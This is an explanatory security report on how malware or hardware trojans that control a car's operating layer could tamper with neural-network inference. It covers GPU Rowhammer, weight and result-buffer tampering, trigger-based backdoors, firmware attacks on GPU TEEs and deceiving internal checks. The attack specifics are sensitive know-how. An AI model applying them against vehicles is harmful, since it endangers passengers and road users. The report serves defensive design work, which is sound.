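GPUThor demonstrates two ways to become root on a machine using an RTX A6000 with ECC on. In the first, three bit flips in a block can cause ECC to change the data to another wrong value without reporting an error. The attacker can then continue as in GPUBreach, even with the IOMMU on. The second method requires the IOMMU to be off and uses two flips, which ECC detects. The GPU takes about 10 milliseconds to stop the attacker's program, but the attack needs less than one millisecond.

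An attacker can also do damage without becoming root. On the same card with ECC on, hammering caused about one uncorrectable error per hour. Each error ended every program on the GPU, which then needed a reset. In a car with the same kind of GPU, the planner would receive no boxes until the reset finished, many frames later.

With ECC on, Lin and colleagues needed about four days to find suitable memory cells, then less than two minutes for the attack. Weak cells differ from card to card, so an attacker would have to repeat the search on each machine. A workstation can run for four days without a break, but a car's computer that runs for only an hour a day would need more than three months to finish the search. The hammering would also compete with the car's own neural networks for the GPU, which might make it noticeable.

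### Which driving computers could be vulnerable

These attacks succeeded on workstation and consumer graphics cards with GDDR6, and none of the teams has published a result for an in-vehicle chip. GPUThor caused no bit flips in tests on cards with HBM or GDDR6X, two other types of graphics memory, or on newer cards with GDDR6.

Most of the driving computers described earlier do not use GDDR6. Orin uses LPDDR5, a low-power memory also common in phones, and Thor uses the faster LPDDR5X. Tesla's Hardware 4 does use GDDR6, but Tesla designed the chip itself, and the number of bit flips depends on the memory controller and the particular memory chips as well as on the type of memory. Whether Hardware 4 is vulnerable is unknown, and only a test on the actual computer could settle it.

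LPDDR is also vulnerable to Rowhammer. Hu and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which 4,800 row activations were enough to flip a bit in LPDDR4, compared with about 139,000 in the older DDR3. Since the CPU and GPU share memory in Orin and Thor, a GPU program might be able to flip bits in the kernel's data without first taking over the GPU's page tables. Nobody has publicly demonstrated this on either chip. The program would have to access memory fast enough and control a row next to one that holds kernel data.

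The attacker would also need to run a program on the driving computer. Cloud companies rent GPUs to strangers, but a driving computer normally runs only the manufacturer's software. The attacker would first have to take over one of its applications, for example through a flaw in how that application handles outside data. Rowhammer could then turn control of the application into control of the kernel.

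### Reported flaws in car software

An ordinary flaw in a driver can give an attacker the same higher privileges without days of hammering memory, as a flaw in nvmap did in 2017. Basu and Staron (2025), in *Understanding the Changing Landscape of Automotive Software Vulnerabilities*, counted 1,663 reported flaws in automotive software from 2018 to September 2024. About two-thirds concerned systems-on-chip, which combine CPU cores, accelerators and other components on one chip. Orin and Thor are both systems-on-chip.

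*An AUTOSAR-Aligned Architectural Study of Vulnerabilities in Automotive SoC Software* (Basu, Haraldsson and colleagues, 2025) examines 180 such flaws for which the researchers could find the source code. They traced each flaw to a part of the chip's software and found 16 root causes across 56 modules. AUTOSAR, a widely used standard for the structure of car software, does not specify separate modules for graphics and neural processors, so the researchers added these to their model.

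The main example, CVE-2024-33049, is in code that scans for Wi-Fi networks rather than in an accelerator driver. It matters for inference if the same kernel also controls the accelerator, because a serious flaw in a Wi-Fi driver can then give an attacker control of the GPU driver, which runs with the same kernel privileges. Manufacturers can reduce this risk by keeping Wi-Fi and similar functions on a separate computer, or in a separate partition under a hypervisor.

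The 180 flaws are not a representative sample. Basu and colleagues started with 1,113 flaws and kept only those with accessible source code, which leaves out flaws in closed-source drivers. They also based their software model largely on Android and Qualcomm code. The study gives good evidence that drivers in car chips contain security flaws, but it doesn't show how common they are in a particular accelerator's driver.

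A newer study by researchers at the University of Gothenburg and Chalmers University of Technology also covers the software around the car. Published in *Software Quality Journal* in September 2026, it examines 413 flaws reported between January 2022 and September 2024. According to Öz, 36.2% were in external applications, 23.5% in chip systems and embedded software, and 14.8% in telematics, which records and transmits data about the car. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Connected-car security risks increasingly sit in apps and cloud services* that about 45% were rated high severity.

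The share for chips is much lower than the two-thirds in the earlier count, probably because the studies collected and classified flaws differently. The earlier count came from searches for the names of individual chips, which can bring in many flaws in components such as Wi-Fi chips. Neither percentage measures how likely an attacker is to reach a driving computer.

The study found that the share of flaws in apps, websites and cloud services has nearly tripled since the previous decade, according to *Cloudy View of Auto's Weak Spot* (gHale, 2026). Some were very basic, such as passwords nobody had changed since installation. A flaw in a phone app may expose only the owner's data, but it can also be a first step toward attacking the car if the app or its cloud service can send the car commands. Srijita Basu, who worked on all three studies, recommends strictly separating the systems that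 control the vehicle from infotainment and other connected functions. Keen Lab's 2017 attack supports this recommendation, because the infotainment computer could send commands to the Autopilot computer's update program.

### Known criminal use

Security researchers carried out all the intrusions described here. Criminals are not publicly known to have taken over a driving computer and changed the output of its neural networks.

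Criminals exploit some flaws in software relevant to cars. The US cybersecurity agency's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used includes 17 automotive-relevant ones from the period of the Gothenburg study, according to Öz. These flaws were not necessarily used against cars, because the same software may also run on phones or servers. Most of the 413 flaws did not appear in any of the sources on exploitation that the researchers checked.

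A cloud service left data from about 800,000 electric Volkswagen, Audi, Seat and Skoda cars accessible on the internet for months, in one of the largest known security failures involving connected cars. gHale reports that ethical hackers discovered the leak and that it was closed before attackers exploited it. The data included precise locations and owners' home addresses, but the leak gave no control over the cars.

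The lack of known criminal cases suggests that such attacks are rare, or at least that criminals have had easier ways to make money. It is weaker evidence that they have never happened, because the catalogue includes only exploitation that somebody has noticed, and malware with root access to a driving computer could delete the logs that would reveal it.

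## What a compromised operating layer can do to an inference

Malware that controls the operating layer can interfere with an inference at five points: the input buffer, which holds the camera frame; the weights; the GPU kernels; the page tables and commands that direct the GPU; and the result buffer, which holds the bounding boxes of detected objects. The operating system's kernel and driver need access to all five to do their work, so malware that controls them normally has it too. Many experiments on such tampering gave the attacker far less access, sometimes only the ability to flip a single bit, so they understate what this malware could do.

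### The input buffer

Malware can overwrite a frame after the camera has delivered it, making the network describe a scene that isn't there. The approved program and weights process the false frame correctly, and the planner receives bounding boxes in the usual format with ordinary confidence scores.

Tencent Keen Security Lab replaced camera images in a real car, a Tesla Model S 75 running 2018 software. Separate programs on the car's Autopilot computer exchanged these images through shared memory. With root access, the team intercepted the images just before they entered two of the car's neural networks and substituted its own.

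The smaller network detected rain by turning the image from a fisheye camera, which faced out through the windscreen, into a score between 0 and 1. The team took an image that scored 0.0113, used an optimisation program to make slightly altered versions, and tested each one on the network in the car. The final image scored 0.8204, although the researchers could hardly tell it from the original. When they fed it to the car, the wipers started running very fast.

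The larger network handled most driving tasks, including lane detection. Strong noise around the left lane line made the line disappear from the network's output, but weaker noise had almost no effect. Three tiny squares drawn on another image made the network detect a lane that did not exist. The team measured these effects in the network's output, not in the car's movements. A test with a patterned picture on a TV screen in front of the windscreen needed no root access, and neither did the road stickers.

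Simulations give a better idea of what altered frames could do to a car's path. In *ML-driven Malware that Targets AV Safety*, Jha, Cui and colleagues (2020) attacked Apollo, Baidu's software for self-driving cars. Apollo tracks objects across frames with a Kalman filter, which predicts where each object should appear next and treats small deviations as noise. It also compares the objects detected by the camera with those detected by other sensors, such as lidar. Crude changes to the image therefore tend to have little effect.

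The malware in this study moved an object's apparent position by small amounts, within the detector's normal error, and the filter followed the false movement. This caused accidents in 299 of 568 simulated runs (52.6%), while attacks on random objects at random times caused none. The malware had to keep shifting the position for only 14 consecutive frames when the object was a pedestrian, and for 48 when it was a vehicle. Jha and colleagues assumed the attacker had access to the live camera feed, for instance through a device on the camera cable. Malware in the operating layer would have the same access without extra hardware.

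*Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar attack on openpilot, driver-assistance software that owners can install in more than 250 car models. A malicious software update altered the camera frames so that the car misjudged the vehicle ahead and accelerated towards it. In simulation, the attack succeeded in every run of four risky scenarios when nothing intervened, and in 82.6% of runs when emergency braking and a human driver's reactions were included. Those interventions stopped all the attacks that used random pixel values. The paper also reports tests on recorded drives and in an actual vehicle.

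Radar or lidar could reveal a false camera frame by contradicting it. This protection is weaker against malware in the operating layer, which could also alter the radar and lidar data if they pass through the same computer. Zhou and colleagues decided against replaying old recordings, partly because a driver would easily notice, but a driverless car lacks that safeguard.

### The weights

The weights normally stay in memory after start-up, so a change to them affects every frame until the next restart. The effect depends largely on which bits change. Many networks store each weight as a 16-bit floating-point number, with one bit for the sign s, five for the exponent e and ten for the fraction m. For ordinary values of e, from 1 to 30, the weight is:

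(−1)^s × 2^(e − 15) × (1 + m/1024)

A weight of 0.5 is stored with an exponent of 14 (01110 in binary) and a fraction of zero, which gives 2^(−1). Flipping the top exponent bit changes the exponent to 30 (11110) and the weight to 2^15 = 32,768, which is 65,536 times as large. The product of this weight and any input will normally be far larger than the other terms in the same sum, so later layers work with a meaningless number.

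*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) produced such flips with Rowhammer on an RTX A6000, a workstation GPU, with ECC off. The attacker and the victim took turns using the GPU. The victim ran five image-recognition networks with 16-bit weights: AlexNet, VGG16, ResNet50, DenseNet161 and InceptionV3. The researchers had found only eight memory cells whose bits they could flip, so they shifted the victim's data in memory until one of those cells held a weight bit whose flip would do damage.

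The table shows how each kind of flip would change a weight of 0.5, and how accurate ResNet50 was after a flip of that kind in one of its weights. Its accuracy before the attack was 80.26%.

| Flipped bit | 0.5 becomes | ResNet50's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Top exponent bit | 32,768 | 0.02% to 0.08% |
| Fourth-highest fraction bit | 0.53125 | 80.24% |
| Lowest fraction bit | about 0.5005 | 80.24% |

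The other four networks' accuracy also fell to about 0.1% when the flip hit the top exponent bit. The test images belong to 1,000 categories, so this is no better than guessing. These figures are the worst results from 50 attempts per network, but eight attempts were enough on average to eliminate more than 99% of the accuracy.

Lin and colleagues found that the attack caused no flips on two other GPUs, an A100 and a laptop RTX 3080, and Hu and colleagues later pointed out how few flips the original work had found. Malware in the operating layer does not face these limits because it can write a new weight directly. ECC would not stop it. The memory system calculates new check bits for whatever software writes, so the false weight looks valid.

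Cars may store their networks' weights differently. Keen Lab found that Tesla had converted its networks' calculations to eight-bit integers, which have no exponent. Flipping one bit changes such an integer by at most 128, in a range of 256 values. A single flip should do less harm, so an attacker would probably have to change more weights.

In an experiment on a cloud server, the damage from overwriting a neural network's weights depended more on the new values than on how many weights changed. Guo, Zhang and Yang (2024), in *GPU Memory Exploitation for Fun and Profit*, deliberately added a buffer overflow flaw to a GPU kernel, then sent the server an oversized input that exploited the flaw to overwrite many weights at once. When they could choose the new values, they made them large. Changing 10% of the weights in the first layer reduced one vision transformer's accuracy from 93.64% to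 0.09%. In a second version of the attack, they could choose where to write but not what, and the values happened to be small. The same network kept 88.54% accuracy even after they overwrote the whole first layer.

A checksum over the weights would detect any of these changes, provided that the malware could not alter the checksum program or its report.

### The GPU kernels

The operating layer also loads the GPU kernels, and the GPU does little to protect them afterwards. Guo and colleagues found that NVIDIA GPUs did not separate code from data in memory, so programs could overwrite code and run data as code. They confirmed the weaknesses on four generations of GPU, from Volta to Ada Lovelace. Lindenmeier and colleagues reproduced one of the attacks on a Jetson development board in 2026. They report that NVIDIA's software also doesn't check that the GPU kernel it launches is the one the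 application requested.

GPUBreach ruined several networks by changing one branch instruction in NVIDIA's cuBLAS library, whose code contained 5,436 branches. Lin and colleagues first changed branches at random, but 1,000 attempts over 24 hours did not produce a general fall in accuracy. A systematic search then found a suitable branch in less than two hours. Changing it altered the networks' running time by less than 7%, so a timing check with a 10% tolerance would not have caught it.

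Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) degraded neural networks by flipping one bit in running code (*Yes, One-Bit-Flip Matters!*). They report that the attack evaded all known defences, generally because those defences examined the model and not the code that runs it.

Both attacks are hard to find by inspecting the model, but a network whose output is no better than chance would soon produce boxes that make no sense. A more careful patch could leave most of the output intact, for example by raising only the confidence score that a "pedestrian" box needs for the program to list it. The planner would then miss some pedestrians but receive everything else as usual. None of these experiments tested such a patch.

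### Page tables and commands

Malware can alter an inference without changing the weights or code by redirecting the GPU to different memory. Each entry in a page table contains a page frame number, which identifies a block of physical memory. *Deep TROJ* (2024) describes an attack that flips a bit in this number so that the network uses the wrong block of weights. A driver that maintains the GPU's page tables can make the same change with an ordinary write.

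A compromised operating system could make the GPU read replacement weights without a checksum detecting it, even if the checksum program is uncompromised. The approved weights are still in memory, and a program on the CPU that reads them through its own page tables will calculate the correct checksum. To catch the replacement, a check has to cover the memory that the GPU uses.

Malware can also change the commands sent to the GPU. Suppose a GPU kernel processes an image of 1,280 by 960 pixels in blocks of 16 by 16, which takes 80 × 60 = 4,800 thread blocks. If malware launches only 80 × 45 = 3,600, the GPU never processes the bottom quarter of the image. That part of the output buffer may still contain values from the previous frame, in which case the planner receives a mixture of new and old information. The GPU reports no error because it has completed the job it received.

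Holding commands back delays a correct result, but malware could also skip the inference entirely and signal that the inference has finished. The application would then read the previous frame's boxes again. One repeated result would probably do little harm, but if the repetition lasted a second, a car at 100 km/h would travel 28 metres on old information. A frame number attached to the result would expose the repetition only if the malware could not write that number too.

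On DriveOS, the GPU server and the hypervisor might stop malware in the guest's kernel from redirecting the GPU's page tables, but the malware could still change the commands that the guest's own applications send.

### The result buffer

Changing the result requires the least knowledge of the network. The bounding boxes around detected objects are a short list of numbers in memory, and malware can delete a pedestrian's box or shift it two metres to the side. Checks on the code, input frame and weights would all pass, because the malware changes the result after the network has run correctly.

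Keen Lab went further and steered its Model S without using a neural network. One program on the Autopilot computer turned the vision system's output into commands for the car, and a separate safety chip forwarded them to the steering. The steering messages carried counters and timestamps to prevent forgery. The team altered the program while it was running so that it sent their steering angles with genuine counters and timestamps. A researcher could then steer with a gamepad connected to a phone, which sent the commands to the car over Wi-Fi or a mobile network.

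The amount of control depended on the driving mode. It was unlimited when the car was parked or travelling at high speed with adaptive cruise control on. After the driver had shifted from reverse to drive, the car apparently treated this as parking and accepted the commands at around 8 km/h. According to Tencent Keen Security Lab, Tesla replied that it had fixed the main vulnerability in updates in 2017 and 2018, before the lab reported this research, and had never seen a customer affected.

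The gamepad experiment is the strongest public evidence that an attacker who controls a driving computer's software can take control of a moving car. We can learn little from it about attacks on inference, because the false commands entered after the networks had run. Even perfect protection of the inference would not have prevented it, so the program that receives the boxes and the one that sends the commands need protection too.

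Zhou and colleagues chose to alter camera frames partly because they expected a driver or a safety system to notice false outputs or commands sooner. This is plausible for abrupt changes. If a pedestrian's box suddenly vanishes, the tracking software may keep predicting the pedestrian's position for a while, and radar may still detect an obstacle. But malware could also move the box directly, a little in each frame, as the attack on Apollo did by altering the image. The planner probably couldn't distinguish the two attacks, since it would receive much the same boxes from both.

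### Random and targeted changes

Random changes to a network tend to either have almost no effect, like the flips in fraction bits, or ruin it, like the flips in exponent bits. A ruined network is dangerous at speed but relatively easy to notice, because boxes would appear and vanish between frames or conflict with data from the other sensors. The car could then switch to a fallback such as a controlled stop. But a targeted change can cause a particular error while the output still looks plausible.

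Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, tested bit flips in openpilot's driving network. They simulated a car travelling at 35 mph behind another vehicle and flipped one pair of bits in the network's weights, out of more than 53 billion possible pairs. When they chose the pair at random, the car left its lane in 1% of runs, the same rate as with no bits flipped.

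The researchers then searched the 100 most influential weights for the pairs that most changed the predicted path in a chosen direction, such as faster or further left. They flipped bits in these weights when the car was already in a risky position, for example close behind the other vehicle. The car then left its lane in 76% of runs and came too close to the vehicle ahead in 42.25%. A hazard arose after 3.6 seconds on average. Flipping the sign bits of two weights picked at random from the top 20 produced either hazard in at most 3% of runs, so choosing influential weights was not enough by itself.

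The search also worked on openpilot 0.10.3, a newer version with a redesigned network and 16-bit weights. In the two scenarios tested, the car left its lane in half the runs. Zhao and colleagues also found that the changes could delay or suppress the system's hazard warnings. All these results come from a simulator, and nobody has publicly repeated them in a car.

Passengers would notice a car leaving its lane, but perhaps too late to prevent a crash. Investigators might not find the cause, because malware in the operating layer could alter the network's weights and restore the originals as soon as the altered ones were no longer needed.

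A backdoor can stay hidden for longer because the change has no visible effect until the input contains a trigger, a pattern chosen by the attacker. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, planted one by flipping a single bit in networks with 32-bit weights. They chose a lower exponent bit in a suitable weight, because flipping the top exponent bit would have ruined the network. Flipping the lower bit might turn 0.75 into 1.5, a far smaller change than from 0.5 to 32,768. They then designed a faint trigger that strongly activated the altered weight.

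Images with the trigger pattern produced the attacker's chosen answer 99.6% of the time on average, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by only 0.06%. One of the four image collections consisted of traffic signs. In Li and colleagues' illustration, a network with a backdoor reads several different speed limit signs as stop signs once they carry the trigger. A test drive without the trigger would almost certainly not reveal the backdoor. However, the experiments did not test a moving car, where distance, lighting and motion blur might weaken a printed trigger.

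With Rowhammer, an attacker can rarely flip the exact bit they need, because only about 0.05% of memory cells are vulnerable, according to *ROBBIN* (2026). Malware in the operating layer can change any or all of the bits. It could even replace all the weights with those of a network the attacker has retrained to miss one kind of object and otherwise behave normally.

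## The argument for treating the operating layer as untrusted

To treat the operating layer as untrusted is to design a car so that its inferences stay correct and on time even when malware controls the kernel and the accelerator driver. Nobody has to believe that malware is already there, only that it might be. The argument for designing cars this way has five premises:

1. The operating layer is too large and exposed for anyone to assume that it has no exploitable flaws.
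2. Whoever controls it can alter an inference.
3. They can also disable or deceive any check that runs inside it.
4. A wrong or late inference can cause a crash.
5. A smaller trusted computing base can protect inference at an acceptable cost.

If all five are true, a car's safety should not depend on the operating layer. Wang and colleagues make a similar case for AvaGPU, their system for protecting urgent GPU tasks from a compromised operating system. They argue that self-driving software is so complex that removing every vulnerability is extremely hard, if not impossible.

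### Flaws in the kernel and driver

Accelerator drivers are large programs. Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *SoK*, a survey of 51 TEE designs for accelerators, counted 1.4 million lines of code in NVIDIA's open-source kernel driver and 5 million in AMD's. Each driver supports many GPU models, so a car would use only part of the code, but that part can still contain a serious flaw. The GPUBreach attack used a flaw in NVIDIA's driver to take over a workstation in under 20 seconds. The researchers confirmed the same flaw on other NVIDIA GPUs and driver versions, according to University of Toronto Mississauga's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability*.

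Flaws can also survive for years in code that thousands of people use and read. *AI Uncovers a 15-Year-Old Linux Kernel Root Vulnerability Hidden Since 2011* (Whittaker, 2026) describes GhostLock, a flaw in the kernel's futex code, which programs use to coordinate access to shared data. The flaw let an ordinary user become root in about five seconds, with a 97% success rate. A car manufacturer can hardly leave futexes out of its kernel, as it can with unneeded drivers.

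A security company found GhostLock with an AI tool, and AI has since made such discoveries much cheaper. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on 4 November 2026, describes an automated pipeline in which AI agents search the Linux kernel for flaws, test whether an attacker could exploit them, and write patches. One run, which cost $1.2 million, confirmed 948 flaws that let a program with ordinary privileges gain higher ones. Kovacs (2026) reports in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* that the agents built working root exploits for all of them, at roughly $1,280 per flaw.

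These results considerably strengthen the first premise for Linux. The number of flaws found and the low price of a root exploit weaken the argument, available to manufacturers before 2026, that the remaining flaws were rare and only a few experts could find them. However, an attacker must first get a program to run on the driving computer to use one of these flaws, and a car's kernel contains only some of the affected code. The results are also weak evidence about QNX, which has a much smaller kernel and runs most drivers as separate processes.

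The best objection to the first premise is that hardening and updates may be enough. AI can help defenders as well as attackers, and the same OpenAI pipeline produced a patch for each of the 948 flaws. OpenAI also reports that the kernel's maintainers are moving quickly to fix them. If this continued for several years, few exploitable flaws might remain.

But nobody knows how many flaws are left. OpenAI found that stronger models discover more of them, so the 948 are probably only the flaws that one model could find. Anthropic reports that its Mythos Preview model found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security. The same model produced privilege-escalation exploits for Linux and other operating systems without human help.

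Recent Linux releases each contain fixes for nearly 2,000 listed vulnerabilities, up from about 500, according to TechSpot (2026). Most of these vulnerabilities probably don't give an attacker root access, because the kernel's maintainers list almost any bug that might affect security, but a car manufacturer still has to decide which fixes it needs, test them with its own software and send them to its cars. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) warns that "discovery alone does not protect users" and that many maintainers must sort through more reports in the same amount of time.

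Linux fixes are public, so attackers can study them while cars are still waiting for the update. When Keen Lab broke into a Tesla in 2016, the car's kernel had a flaw that had been public for about three years. Updates make a successful attack less likely, and every manufacturer should provide them. But they don't guarantee that the kernel is free of flaws on any given day, so they don't justify making a car's safety depend on the kernel.

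A manufacturer could instead use seL4, an operating system kernel of roughly ten thousand lines of code that has been proved correct. This would answer the first premise, but a kernel this small leaves out most of what a driving computer needs, including the accelerator driver. The driver would still be large and unproven, so the manufacturer would have to isolate it from everything else, much as the argument recommends.

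### What control of the kernel gives an attacker

In their work on AegisDNN, Xiang and colleagues object to the second premise. They argue that an attacker who has compromised the operating system still cannot trivially change the memory of other processes, because each process has its own virtual memory. They use this argument to justify limiting how much data the attacker in their experiments can corrupt.

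This is reasonable for malware with only partial control, such as malware that can flip a few bits but cannot yet run its own code in the kernel. It is much less convincing for malware that runs as part of the kernel. The kernel maintains the page tables that separate processes, so the malware can give itself access to any process's memory. It would still have to find the weights or the result buffer, which takes skill, but Keen Lab found and replaced camera images in a Tesla without the source code.

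Wang and colleagues assume the stronger attacker, who can run any code in the normal world and read or write all of its memory. In one of the attacks they tested, the malware lowered the GPU's clock frequency through its control registers so that a correct result would arrive late. It didn't touch the network's data.

Malware in the kernel can also stop a program meant to detect it, change that program's code or give it false data. WarpGuard, for instance, records which instructions the CPU and GPU execute and sends this record to a verifier. Lindenmeier and colleagues state that both the program making the record and the operating system underneath it must be trustworthy. Malware that controlled the kernel could alter the record before the verifier received it, or send one from an earlier, normal run.

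Internal checks are worth having, but a manufacturer can't rely on them to stop a well-prepared attacker. Malware has to find every check before it can disable them all, so a car could have dozens, with a separate microcontroller that raises an alarm if any of them stops reporting. This would probably catch malware written without knowledge of that particular car. But an attacker could study the software beforehand on a car they own, then have the malware send the expected reports itself.

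Checking the weights outside the operating system's reach only partly protects inference, because the kernel could still direct the GPU to different weights.

### From a wrong inference to a crash

The fourth premise has good support in simulation, where altered camera frames and weights caused collisions or made cars leave their lanes. Tracking software, radar or emergency braking can often compensate for a single wrong inference. But the attack on Apollo got past the tracking software with small, consistent shifts over a number of frames, and malware in the operating layer can keep making such shifts indefinitely.

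A more serious objection is that malware with this much control may not need the neural network. Keen Lab bypassed the network when it steered a Tesla with a gamepad. If malware can do the same in a current car, protecting only the inference achieves little.

This objection is correct. Protected inference makes a car safer only if something also protects the commands that reach the steering and brakes. Signing the commands isn't enough if the signing program runs under the compromised operating system, because malware could make it sign false ones.

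One solution is to put the planner and the command program inside the protected environment along with the inference. This would protect the whole path from camera to steering, but it would make the trusted computing base much larger because planners are complex.

Another option is to place a small, independent monitor between the driving computer and the actuators. In the robot that Lindenmeier and colleagues use as their example, an isolated safety monitor checks that the software is running as intended, and can slow or stop the robot before an unsafe command reaches the motors. A car's monitor could also compare each command with the detected objects and block any that would accelerate the car towards a pedestrian. The planner could then remain outside the trusted computing base.

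Such a monitor would need bounding boxes it could trust, because otherwise malware could delete a pedestrian's box and then accelerate. Protected inference is therefore most useful when the component that uses its results is equally well protected. The monitor would also need a way to stop the car safely without help from the operating system, since the malware could send no commands.

### What four designs trust

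The fifth premise is that every protection depends on some hardware and software behaving correctly. Researchers disagree about which components to trust, and the table compares four designs.

| Design | Operating system and driver | Accelerator | What else must be trustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AegisDNN | Untrusted | Untrusted | An Intel CPU with SGX, Intel's TEE for parts of a program, and the code inside it |
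| AvaGPU | Untrusted | Trusted, including its firmware | The CPU, the secure world's software, stage-2 translation and AvaGPU's own compiler |
| WarpGuard | Trusted | Trusted | CUDA, the program that records execution, and the verifier |
| GuardNN | Untrusted | Trusted | The manufacturer that builds the accelerator and installs its secret key |

WarpGuard is the exception because it addresses the stage of an attack before the attacker has reached the operating system. Most of its authors work at NVIDIA, so at least some experts in this hardware see value in protecting inference while still trusting the driver.

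AegisDNN trusts neither the GPU nor the memory chips. But it can only protect calculations that run on the CPU, and it runs some layers of the network on the untrusted GPU to save time. It also requires an Intel processor, while the driving computers in the Volvo, Tesla and NVIDIA examples all use Arm processors.

The trusted software in these designs is smaller than an ordinary operating layer, though not always small. Wang, Huang and colleagues report that AvaGPU adds about 7,400 lines of code to a secure hypervisor of 35,000 lines and a secure monitor of about 500,000. A car with TrustZone already depends on its secure monitor, so the additional risk comes mainly from the new code. GuardNN's prototype has 21,800 lines, of which 9,000 describe the accelerator.

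A flaw in more privileged code can do more damage, so the number of lines of code isn't a complete measure of risk. The survey criticises designs that put too much code into the most privileged software. One design added about 22,000 lines to a component that had fewer than 10,000. An attacker who found a flaw there might bypass the protection and gain more control than they would by compromising the ordinary kernel.

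The added running time varies even more than size. AvaGPU slowed programs by 15.87% on average on a Jetson AGX Orin, so 30 ms of work would take about 35 ms, still within a 50 ms deadline. GuardNN added at most 3.1% to the running time on an FPGA, but that prototype protected only confidentiality. In a simulation that included integrity protection, Hua and colleagues found an overhead of about 5% for VGG, an image-recognition network. Signing each output took another 4.8 ms on the FPGA prototype's small microcontroller, almost a tenth of the time available for a frame.

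Running a whole network inside SGX would be far too slow for most driving tasks. Compared with a GPU, Xiang and colleagues measured a slowdown of 4.7 times for PilotNet, a small driving network, and more than 40 times for AlexNet. At a 40-fold slowdown, a 30 ms inference would take 1.2 seconds. The fifth premise is therefore plausible for designs that keep the work on an accelerator, but the evidence comes from research prototypes and simulations, not from cars in production.

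### A trojan in the accelerator

Researchers have shown that a smaller trusted computing base can also fail, in both hardware and firmware. In *Evil from Within*, presented at the ACSAC security conference in 2024, Warnecke, Speith and colleagues hid a backdoor in a commercial Xilinx accelerator design that runs neural networks on FPGAs. The modified accelerator misclassified stop signs as right-of-way signs whenever a trigger pattern appeared in the image.

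The attack begins before or during manufacturing, when someone adds a small, programmable circuit, known as a hardware trojan, to the accelerator. At this point the attacker doesn't need to know which network the accelerator will run, and the trojan does nothing. After the car is in use, the attacker obtains a copy of its network, calculates which weights to change, and loads the new values into the trojan.

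An accelerator usually can't hold a whole network, so the driving computer sends it the weights in portions. The trojan compares the arriving data with a stored list and replaces a weight when it finds a match. For traffic signs, changing 30 parameters was enough, and the trigger covered 6.25% of the image. The trojan enlarged the circuit by 0.24% and did not slow it down.

The approved weights in the car's memory never change, so their signature or checksum would always be correct. AvaGPU, WarpGuard and GuardNN all trust the accelerator and are not designed to detect this attack. AegisDNN would protect the layers it runs on the CPU, but not those on the GPU. A manufacturer could try to find the trojan by reconstructing the circuit from the chip, which is difficult, or could repeat some calculations on a different type of processor.

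Few attackers could do this, however, because they would need access to the chip's design or factory and, later, to the car itself, for example through an update, a workshop or a remote intrusion. Warnecke and colleagues think large adversaries such as nation states have these capabilities. The network in the experiment was also tiny. If 30 parameters were 0.069% of the total, it had about 43,000, compared with the 40 million weights in Volvo's current network. A backdoor in a much larger network might require more changes, and so a larger trojan.

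### MOLE and the GPU's hidden processor

The second failure needs much less access. *MOLE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) attacked TEEs for Arm's Mali GPUs from an ordinary kernel, without changing the hardware. It targeted designs such as StrongBox and CAGE, which keep the large GPU driver outside the trusted computing base and protect only the parts that seem critical for security.

A Mali GPU contains a microcontroller that schedules the GPU's work and connects it with the operating system. The designers of these TEEs treated the microcontroller as part of the trusted GPU, but the untrusted kernel loads its firmware whenever the GPU starts. The researchers changed the firmware to write a test value to ordinary memory, and the GPU accepted the changed firmware without verifying it. They then had the firmware write to memory that the TEE was supposed to protect, and that write also succeeded.

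These TEEs encrypt data while it passes through the untrusted driver. They decrypt it for the GPU to process only after blocking the kernel's access to that memory. Malicious firmware can wait for the decryption and then access the data from inside the GPU. *FAARM* (Hasan, 2025) reports that MOLE can copy protected data at more than 40 megabytes per second and change inference results, with almost no effect on speed. The attacker needs only kernel privileges, which these TEEs were supposed to protect against.

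Verifying the firmware would address the problem but make the trusted computing base much larger. Lu and colleagues estimate that the firmware-related code has 60,000 lines, while a TEE of this type has about 5,000. Hasan proposes moving only the essential steps into the secure monitor, which would check the manufacturer's signature, reject older versions with known flaws, and lock the firmware's memory. Without the lock, malware could wait for the check to succeed and then replace the firmware before the GPU used it. Verification took 1.34 ms on average in a software emulation, but Hasan did not test the proposal on a real GPU.

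MOLE doesn't apply directly to Orin or Thor, which have NVIDIA GPUs. According to Lu and colleagues, NVIDIA uses a separate secure processor to verify firmware, although it has published few details. AvaGPU trusts the GPU's firmware, so its guarantee on Orin depends on this verification. A customer may also be unable to confirm that the right firmware is running. Wang, Huang and colleagues found that 34 of the 44 accelerators used in the designs they surveyed didn't support attestation.

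These two failures count against the fifth premise in different ways. The trojan affects a chip that the car has to trust whether or not it trusts the operating system, so keeping the operating system in the trusted computing base would not help. MOLE was possible because the designers did not treat the code that loads the firmware as part of the trusted computing base, although their guarantee depended on it. But an attacker who can use MOLE already controls the kernel, which in a car without any TEE would be enough to change the inference. Even a flawed TEE therefore adds an obstacle, provided that engineers do not remove other protections because they believe it is perfect.

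### Regulations and standards

Regulators require manufacturers to consider such attacks, but do not tell them to distrust the operating system. The most important binding rule is UN Regulation No. 155, which the European Union has applied to all new cars since July 2024. To get a vehicle type approved, a manufacturer must identify its critical elements, assess the risks to them, take proportionate measures and test whether those measures work. The manufacturer must also be able to detect attacks on its vehicles and analyse them afterwards.

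An annex to the regulation lists threats that manufacturers must consider, including malicious software and manipulation of a vehicle's code or data. The corresponding measures include access control to protect code and data. A TEE could provide this, but so could an ordinary operating system with suitable permissions. The United States does not apply the regulation, and its federal guidance on vehicle cybersecurity is voluntary.

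ISO/SAE 21434, an international standard from 2021, describes how to carry out such a risk assessment. Engineers list what needs protection, such as a network's weights, and describe how an attacker could damage it. They then rate each attack's possible harm and feasibility, and decide whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk. The standard does not prescribe particular technologies, so a manufacturer that considers a kernel takeover unlikely enough may keep the kernel in its trusted computing base.

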